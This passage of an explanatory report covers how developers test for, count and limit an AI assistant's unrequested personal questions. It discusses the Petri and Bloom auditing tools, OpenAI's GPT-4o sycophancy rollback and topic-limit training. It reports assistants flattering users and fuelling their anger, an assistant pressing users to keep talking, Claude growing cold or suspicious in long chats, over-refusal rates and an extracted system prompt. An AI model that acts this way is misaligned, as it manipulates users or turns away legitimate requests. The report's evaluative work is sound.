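Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a free tool for this kind of testing. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. A model called the auditor simulates the user and any software the tested model can operate, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, which researchers can change or add to. In a pilot that tested 14 models on 111 such descriptions, five models took turns as auditor and judge, producing 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model.

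Most of the pilot concerned matters such as deception and sabotage, so its results have little to do with small talk. But a researcher could instruct the auditor to ask about postage, thank the assistant and leave, and could add a scoring dimension for unrequested questions. The main danger would be that the auditor prompts those questions itself. Early versions asked leading questions and sometimes pushed models into the behaviour being tested. If a simulated customer mentions a stressful job, the assistant's question about it is no longer unrequested. Anthropic has reduced this problem but says the auditor is still imperfect in this respect, and it considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

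Petri is meant for finding unexpected behaviour, whereas Bloom, another of Anthropic's tools, measures a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour and any examples.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays the user in each scenario until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
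4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Bloom is designed to provoke the behaviour, so an elicitation rate of 20% for personal questions would not mean that one real conversation in five contains them.

To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd habits, one at a time, and hid those prompts from Bloom's simulated user and judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the altered one in the transcripts. Bloom detected the habit of forming emotional bonds with users, and also found "some propensity for inappropriate emotional bonding" in the ordinary Claude. These results are good evidence that Bloom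 can detect a strong conversational habit, but a slight one, of the kind training might produce by accident, would be harder to separate from normal behaviour.

The result can depend heavily on which model plays the user. One of the planted habits made Claude increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. With most simulated users, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points, but with GPT-5 they differed by only about 1. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was barely there. Repeating the conversations with three different simulated users, as Lu and colleagues did in the Assistant Axis study, is a sensible precaution.

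#### Testing what came before

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) varied what a simulated user had revealed earlier in a conversation while keeping the latest message equally personal. They graded messages by how personal they were, from small talk, which reveals nothing, through facts, preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability. Some conversations became gradually more personal, some became gradually less personal, and some stayed at one level. Each model had 126 conversations of each pattern, and judges applied INTIMA and two other benchmarks to its replies at several points in the conversation.

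Models replied differently to equally personal messages depending on the earlier conversation, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. The difference seemed to depend on how much deep disclosure had accumulated, not on its order or its most intimate moment. The effect shrank after the user returned to shallow subjects, but it usually lasted for several turns. This qualifies Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. A test that presents each message by itself would miss the effect.

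Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in recorded conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the people most consistently when the user stepped back from personal disclosure, much as the postal user did by thanking the assistant and returning to work. If developers simulate only users who become steadily more open, they will therefore miss a moment when models seem especially likely to misjudge what the user wants. The comparison comes from emotional support, though, and a customer with an errand may step back more abruptly.

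### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 simulated conversations about practical tasks and finds no unrequested questions. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

So with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. When a test finds no cases, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately this upper limit.

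| Conversations without a single case | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100, as in one of Bloom's published test suites | About 1 in 34 |
| 555, as in Petri's pilot for each model | About 1 in 186 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Making the guarantee ten times stronger takes ten times as many conversations, which is feasible with simulated users but not with employees chatting by hand.

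The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running 100 scenarios thirty times each reveals less than 3,000 different conversations would, because a habit triggered only by a situation outside those 100 would never appear. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every case. If the judge misses one in ten, the limit rises to about 1 in 900.

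### Expert testers and trials on real users

Employees who spend time talking to a new model can notice problems nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls this kind of testing "vibe checks" and describes the testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well. An automatic test for closing questions would give a graceful question and a nosy one the same score, but a person can tell them apart. OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins this way.

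Testers can't hold enough conversations to find rare behaviour, and they may not behave like customers. Someone whose job is to explore a model's personality, for example, will probably answer its questions with interest. It is also hard to justify delaying a release because a tester feels something is wrong, especially when every measurement looks good.

The last stage before a full release is usually an A/B test on a small share of users, whose real tasks no simulation can fully imitate. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

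But a rare problem can be hard to see in such averages. If unrequested questions occur in 0.1% of conversations and every user who gets one responds with a thumbs-down, the share of conversations with a thumbs-down rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Usage measures could even make the questions look beneficial, since the postal user sent several extra messages before turning the assistant off. A trial could catch the problem if the developer also tracked how often the assistant asks another question after a user writes that they need to go.

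### Counts in production traffic

After release, a developer can use a judge model to check a sample of real conversations for the behaviour. This is the only way to learn how common it is in actual use, and the sample can include situations no tester imagined. Counting words, as OpenAI did with the goblins, isn't enough to identify unrequested questions, because that depends on what the user came for and whether an answer to the question would have helped.

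Even an accurate judge gives mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose unrequested questions occur in 0.1% of conversations. The judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an unrequested question | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Doesn't contain one | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
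| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. A developer who counted every flag would report a rate of nearly 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate.

If a test were built to provoke the behaviour and half its conversations contained an unrequested question, about 99% of the same judge's flags would be correct. A judge's accuracy in such a test is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on ordinary traffic.

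A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But a small error in the judge's assumed false positive rate can distort the result. If the judge flags 1.1% of harmless conversations and the developer believes it flags 1%, the formula gives about 0.21%, more than twice the true rate.

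To count a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations, developers need a precise measure of the judge's false-alarm rate, which takes thousands of conversations checked by people. Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 is perfect, but this came from 40 transcripts. That was enough to show that its scores broadly agree with people's, which is what Bloom needs for comparing models. But even if all 40 transcripts had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 7%, so they can't support a count of something that rare.

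One remedy is to check every flagged conversation again. If a second judge were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, it would confirm 81 of the real cases and about 10 of the false alarms, so around 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two language models probably share some of their mistakes, which would reduce the benefit. Human reviewers would do better, but they would have to read more than a thousand private conversations to find 90 real cases. The developer would need to get users' permission, remove identifying details or limit the sample.

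### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update is the clearest published example of how a company weighs such evidence before a release. The fault was sycophancy rather than unrequested questions, but both concern the assistant's manner, and the case involved most of the stages described above.

#### The update and its tests

GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

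OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an invented example, flattery lowers a reply's score on the main signal by 0.2 and raises its score from users' ratings by 0.3. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.15. With the same scores but equal weights, flattery raises the combined score by 0.05, so training makes it more frequent.

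The results of OpenAI's written tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its deployment tests tracked it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but OpenAI had not made that work part of the release process.

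OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried it were positive.

#### The reversal

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored users' feedback and its own internal signals over the weekend. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

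OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. It promised changes to training and system prompts. In a blog post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's initial explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and calls the statement relatively thin.

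The fuller account followed on May 2. In it, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to change its process:

- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and block a launch over personality, reliability, deception or hallucination even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback.
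- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would improve its written tests and A/B tests, add tests for sycophancy, and measure adherence to the Model Spec better.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

#### Whether the testers should have prevailed

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on the second account, Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results. OpenAI largely agrees. But both are judging in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about most updates, their unease would have been a weak reason to stop this one.

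OpenAI could have delayed the update with little harm, since it wasn't fixing an emergency. A few more days would have let the testers work out what felt wrong and let someone write prompts to measure it. When testers have only a vague impression of a problem, it may be best to use that impression to decide what to test next, and to hold the launch until the results are in.

The A/B test misled OpenAI because users' ratings had helped to train the model, and users' reactions then helped to decide whether it was ready. If people tend to reward flattery, both stages share that bias, and a good trial result adds little assurance. A friendly, unrequested question about someone's job could pass a trial in the same way. People may enjoy being asked, at least once, and a thumbs-up doesn't record objections about privacy and attention.

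Despite the promised changes, ChatGPT users complained six months later that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI's investigation led it to the model's habit of mentioning goblins. The changes may still have prevented other problems, but nobody outside the company knows. A test for sycophancy can't be expected to find overfamiliarity, and developers will keep finding habits they have no test for.

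### Deciding about a release

Outsiders usually see only part of the evidence behind a decision like this. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence both of how models behave and of the process their developers followed. OpenAI's account of the rollback is unusual in providing a good deal of both. It revealed that testers had been uneasy before the release, which outsiders could not have learned from seeing GPT-4o flatter people.

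Companies can also claim more than their tests support. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the system card for the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, objects to broad claims about a model's alignment that rest on counts of flags in everyday simulated tasks. It argues that OpenAI should write "better on the evals" if that is what the company means. Similarly, a model that asks fewer questions in INTIMA has improved on that test, but it may still ask postal customers personal or philosophical questions they didn't request.

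The most useful evidence about unrequested questions before a release would come from comparing the new model with the current one in the same few thousand practical conversations, with several simulated users. The judge's errors matter less in a comparison, provided they affect both models equally. The developer should decide in advance how large an increase in these questions would delay the launch, because it is tempting to excuse a bad result once the rest of the model is ready.

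The limit for release should depend on what the assistant asks and whether it persists. An occasional friendly question that the user can ignore is a small fault, and a developer could reasonably release the model, monitor its use and correct the behaviour later. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, so mistakes of this kind are relatively easy to reverse. Developers have much less reason to tolerate a model that keeps asking after the user has declined, or that seeks health details it doesn't need. Restoring an earlier version would stop the questions, but the company would already have the users' answers in its records.

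## How developers limit the behaviour in products

Developers can sometimes limit an unwanted habit without retraining the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery before starting to restore the previous version of the model. A company can also check messages against a list of permitted subjects, insert reminders into long chats, or give users settings. These measures are quick to introduce and easy to reverse, but they can block things users want, and they leave the trained habit in place, as OpenAI's ban on mentioning goblins in Codex did.

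### What Anthropic has told Claude about questions

Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses for Claude's website and mobile apps. xAI has also put prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub, so Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, slightly overstates the case by calling Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts for its chat products. The archive in Anthropic's *System Prompts* goes back to July 2024, long enough to show that the company has changed its approach to questions. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French page that gives the prompt in English.

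| Prompt | Anthropic's instructions about questions |
|---|---|
| July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | After writing code, ask whether the user wants an explanation |
| November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Show curiosity and ask relevant questions, but avoid "peppering" people with them |
| February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feel free to "lead or drive the conversation", with at most one short follow-up question per reply |
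| May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 | Try not to ask more than one question per reply |
| November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Try to answer an ambiguous request before asking for clarification |
| February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Never ask the person to keep talking |
| April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attempt the task instead of interviewing the person first, and let people leave |
| July 2026, Claude Opus 5 | Show curiosity and ask relevant questions, no more than one per reply, and let people leave |

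Claude had the most freedom in February 2025, when Anthropic told it in a prompt that it could suggest topics and take the conversation in new directions, and that it particularly enjoyed discussing open philosophical questions. In the same prompt, Anthropic told it to address the task at hand and avoid tangents, so it could follow either instruction after answering a practical question, such as one about postage. By July 2025, Anthropic was more cautious about questions on what it was like to be Claude, and told Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid long abstract speculation when answering them.

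The limit of one question per reply wouldn't have prevented the postal conversation, because that assistant asked its questions one at a time. The April 2026 instruction is much more relevant. The postal assistant tried to "elicit another turn" when the user was ready to end the conversation, and under this instruction Claude should not do that.

The instructions haven't become steadily stricter. Anthropic's wording about curiosity in the Opus 5 prompt is almost the same as in November 2024, though the Opus 4.7 prompt, which came between them, left it out. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, with the previous one. According to a summary Willison had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna write, Anthropic removed its explicit rules against thanking users for reaching out and against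 inviting them to keep talking.

The removal could mean that the newer model no longer needed the rules. Willison guessed the same in April about another rule, which told Claude to avoid words such as "honestly", but Anthropic had put it back by July, in the prompt for Opus 5. A missing instruction is therefore weak evidence that the habit has gone.

### How well written instructions work

The system prompt can change how a model behaves. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in Claude's web prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the same model used through the API without a system prompt. It has published no such comparison for unrequested questions.

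Anecdotes suggest that closing questions are hard to eliminate. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a well-known cartoon hedgehog, and Claude offers an original character instead, without asking a question. When Willison tried the same request, Claude copied the example almost word for word but ended with a useful offer, asking whether he wanted to add the child's name or age or change the colours.

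OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts, but in August 2025 users extracted what appears to be the one for GPT-5. It banned closing offers such as "would you like me to" and allowed at most one clarifying question, at the start of the reply. If the copy is genuine, the instruction worked poorly, because users were complaining about those offers. Meta's suggested prompt for Llama 4 instead relies on the model to detect when a user wants small talk.

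An instruction to ask less can also make an assistant guess more. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude to ask a question before starting only when it couldn't answer without the missing information, and to try its tools first. This suits a user who wants a quick answer, but undoing a bad guess about a large program takes far longer than answering a question about it. Some programmers objected online that they already had to tell Claude to ask more questions because it made decisions that harmed their projects.

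Willison found that Claude also receives instructions about memory, tools and ending conversations that Anthropic doesn't publish with its system prompts. Anthropic doesn't apply the published prompts to models used through its API, so a business that builds on Claude has to write its own rules about questions.

### Topic limits for business chatbots

A business may want its assistant to discuss only its own services. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit that sits between the user and the model, can enforce this. For each subject, the developer writes sample messages, such as several ways of asking when a parcel will arrive, and a rule for handling them. When a customer writes, the program finds the samples closest in meaning, and a language model uses them to label the message. A message labelled as a delivery question goes to the assistant, while one on a forbidden subject gets a fixed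 reply.

This kind of filter checks only what the customer writes, so it can't stop the assistant from asking an unrequested question. If the assistant asks a customer what she does for a living and she replies that she is a nurse, the filter would let the question through and reject her answer. To stop the question, the developer has to check the assistant's replies too, which NeMo Guardrails also allows.

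#### Training a model to stay on topic

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse changes of subject. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues used language models to write 1,080 conversations in nine areas, including banking, travel and health, each with detailed instructions about what the assistant could discuss. They then added "distractors", user messages that try to change the subject, and trained models to answer them with a fixed apology and refusal. They tested the models on the banking conversations, which they had kept out of the training data.

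Abrupt changes of subject are the easiest to recognise. If the assistant has just booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. Most of the machine-written distractors were obvious, so the researchers asked two experts to write five distractors for each of 20 banking conversations. The table shows how models did on this harder test.

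| Model | Distractors refused | Ordinary messages wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, with written instructions only | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model, before the training | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| The same model, trained on conversations written by GPT-4 Turbo | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| The same model, trained on conversations written by Mixtral | 94.9% | 3.3% |

Training helped, but the version that refused the most distractors also refused far more ordinary messages. If each ordinary message has the same independent 3.3% risk of being refused, a customer who sends six has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong refusal. With the version trained on GPT-4 Turbo's conversations, the chance is about 3%.

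The strictest model's trade-off looks worse when customers rarely change the subject. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 messages to a company are off topic. The strictest model would refuse about 19 of those and about 32 of the 980 ordinary messages, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. The other trained version would refuse about 15 off-topic messages and 5 ordinary ones. Most companies should prefer the second, because answering a stray question about beaches usually does less harm than turning away a customer with a real problem.

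Training a model to stay on topic needn't make it worse at other things. When Sreedhar and colleagues added their topic-following data to a smaller model's usual training, its score on MT-Bench, a two-turn test of general helpfulness, rose from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10. Nearly all the models they tested became easier to distract as conversations got longer, so a business can't judge a topic limit from the first few messages. Because every distracting message came from a user, the results don't show whether the training stops an assistant from changing the subject on its own.

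### Reminders in long conversations

In long chats, Anthropic adds a text it calls the long_conversation_reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. The reminder lets a conversation continue, unlike Microsoft's cap on Bing's chats, and is much simpler than activation capping. Anthropic describes the reminder's purpose in its prompts but reports no measurements of its effect.

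In 2025 users complained that Claude suddenly became cold in long chats or started to suspect them of being mentally ill, and many blamed the reminder. The complaints don't show how often this happened or whether the reminder caused it. The reminder is a plausible cause because it arrives with the user's own message, so Claude's manner can change when the user has written nothing unusual. Ding and colleagues found that their own reminder acted as a general reset, and a reset could remove friendliness the user liked along with any unwanted drift.

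In July 2025, Anthropic's prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 to point out flaws in dubious theories and to watch for users losing touch with reality, even in conversations that had started harmlessly. Repeated to the model over many turns, those instructions could make it treat a novelist or an amateur physicist as a patient. By November, Anthropic had added that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality. In July 2026, it told Opus 5 to raise such concerns kindly, without auditing the conversation. Anthropic gives no reason for these changes, but they address what people had complained about.

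Some suspicion is justified because a model that encourages a user's delusions can do serious harm. However, mistakes in these reminders are likely to make Claude too strict. Users can imitate Anthropic's messages, so Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. This is a sensible protection against trickery, but it also prevents Anthropic from using a reminder to relax a restriction that doesn't fit the conversation.

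Critics of the reminders argued for a separate program that checks for signs of danger and intervenes only when it finds them. Most long conversations would be unaffected, but the program would raise many false alarms because such danger is rare.

### Settings that users control

Some products show reminders to the user instead of giving them to the model. In August 2025 OpenAI added a message to ChatGPT that appears during long sessions and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Nobody requested this question either, but the user can dismiss it with one click without disclosing anything. The message is also based on the measured length of the session, information Claude apparently lacked when it told people to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning. Because the message appears only in long sessions, it doesn't prevent an assistant from asking personal questions in the first five minutes.

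Personality settings may help someone who wants a brisker assistant, because they can hide a habit, as ChatGPT's Professional and Efficient personalities did with the goblins. On Claude, users can describe the tone they prefer or choose a writing style. These settings help only people who know about them, and the postal user had no reason to look for one until the assistant had already asked its questions.

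Users can also tell the assistant to stop asking, and if they put this in their standing instructions, it should apply to every new chat. How well this works depends on the model, and the forum user couldn't stop GPT-5's closing offers. A broad instruction like "never ask me questions" also rules out useful questions, such as which country a parcel is going to.

Memory controls limit what an assistant can bring up later. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since August 25, 2026, users can see everything Claude remembers about them and edit or delete any item. Claude leaves subjects such as health and beliefs out of its memory unless the user switches them on. This default should make Claude less likely to ask about someone's symptoms a week after they mentioned them, but Claude could also forget a severe allergy that matters when the user orders dinner. The default also doesn't stop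 Claude from asking about health in the current chat, or delete the answer from that chat's record.

### A parcel company and a bereaved customer

Suppose a parcel company wants its assistant to discuss only deliveries, and redirects a dead person's parcel only to whoever is dealing with the estate. A customer writes that her father died last week and asks whether a parcel addressed to him, due on Friday, can come to her house instead.

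A strict topic filter has to label each message, even when a customer mentions a death in the family while asking to change a delivery address. If the filter labels her message "change of address", the assistant can help. If it labels the message "death in the family", she gets a fixed reply that the assistant can only discuss deliveries, even though she asked about a delivery. The developer can add sample messages that mention a death, but customers will keep writing things nobody anticipated.

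The company could instead write an instruction that lets the assistant use judgement: "Help with deliveries only. If a customer mentions something painful, acknowledge it briefly and continue with the delivery. Ask about their personal life only if the answer affects the delivery." The assistant would then say it was sorry about her father, ask whether she was dealing with his estate, and explain how to redirect the parcel.

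An assistant with no limit might give the same reply and also ask what her father was like or how she is coping. Some bereaved people would welcome the question, but this customer came to redirect a parcel and may be making a dozen similar requests that day.

| What she writes | Strict topic filter | Written instruction | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks to redirect the parcel | Helps or refuses, depending on the label | Offers condolences, asks about the estate and helps | Probably helps, but may ask about her grief |
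| She adds that she can't believe he is gone | Refuses, because this isn't about a delivery | Replies kindly in a sentence or two | May begin a long conversation about loss |
| She asks how to close his bank account | Refuses | Suggests that she contact the bank | Answers, perhaps wrongly |
| She writes that she doesn't want to live | Refuses, unless the developer made an exception | Depends on the model, unless the instruction covers emergencies | Depends on the model |

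The written instruction is the best choice for this company, but it isn't reliable. GPT-4 Turbo had only written instructions in the banking test, and it went along with nearly half of the experts' distractors. A persistent customer could probably get advice about the bank account too, but a parcel company can tolerate that failure. A business whose assistant can issue refunds or discuss medicines should put stricter checks on those subjects and still let the assistant offer condolences.

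Developers need to handle the last row explicitly in every design, because a fixed reply about deliveries would be a terrible answer to someone in danger. In Claude's own apps, Anthropic tells Opus 5 to put the wellbeing of a person in distress ahead of completing the task as asked. The parcel company wouldn't get that instruction through the API, so it would need to write its own. It would have to word the instruction carefully, because quick help with the parcel is probably best for most grieving customers.

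### When limits remove too much

A blanket ban on personal questions would stop the parcel assistant from asking, "Are you dealing with your father's estate?" The question is painful, but the company can't redirect the parcel without the answer. A rule based on a question's purpose, such as asking only when the answer affects the task, would allow it.

Limits on this behaviour can also discourage ordinary kindness, such as offering condolences, which involves no question. When Claude gained a memory in autumn 2025, a user published what appeared to be new instructions for it to keep a professional emotional distance and watch for signs of dependence, including users saying that talking to Claude helps. A few people who say this may be relying on Claude too much, but most are probably just being polite. An assistant that grows distant when thanked is slightly unpleasant to most of these users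 in order to address a problem that few of them have.

Developers have published very little about this drawback. The closest figures are the shares of ordinary messages that models wrongly refused in the banking test, between 0.3% and 3.3% in the table above. They measure how often a customer would fail to get an answer, but not whether the answers were kind or whether the assistant still asked the questions it needed to. The method could even hide the problem, because Sreedhar and colleagues identified refusals partly by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry". A reply that offered condolences and then redirected the parcel could therefore count as a refusal.

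A developer could measure a limit's drawbacks by testing it on two sets of conversations, one where a personal question is needless and one where the task depends on it. In an invented example, the limit cuts needless questions from 5% of the first set to 1%, but cuts necessary ones from 90% of the second set to 70%. If one conversation in ten needs a personal question, then in 1,000 conversations the limit prevents 36 needless questions and loses 20 necessary ones. The limit is worth having only if losing a necessary question does less than 1.8 times the harm of asking a needless one. That condition would almost certainly fail for the parcel company, because a needless question takes a few seconds and causes the customer some discomfort, while without a necessary one her father's parcel could go to the wrong person.
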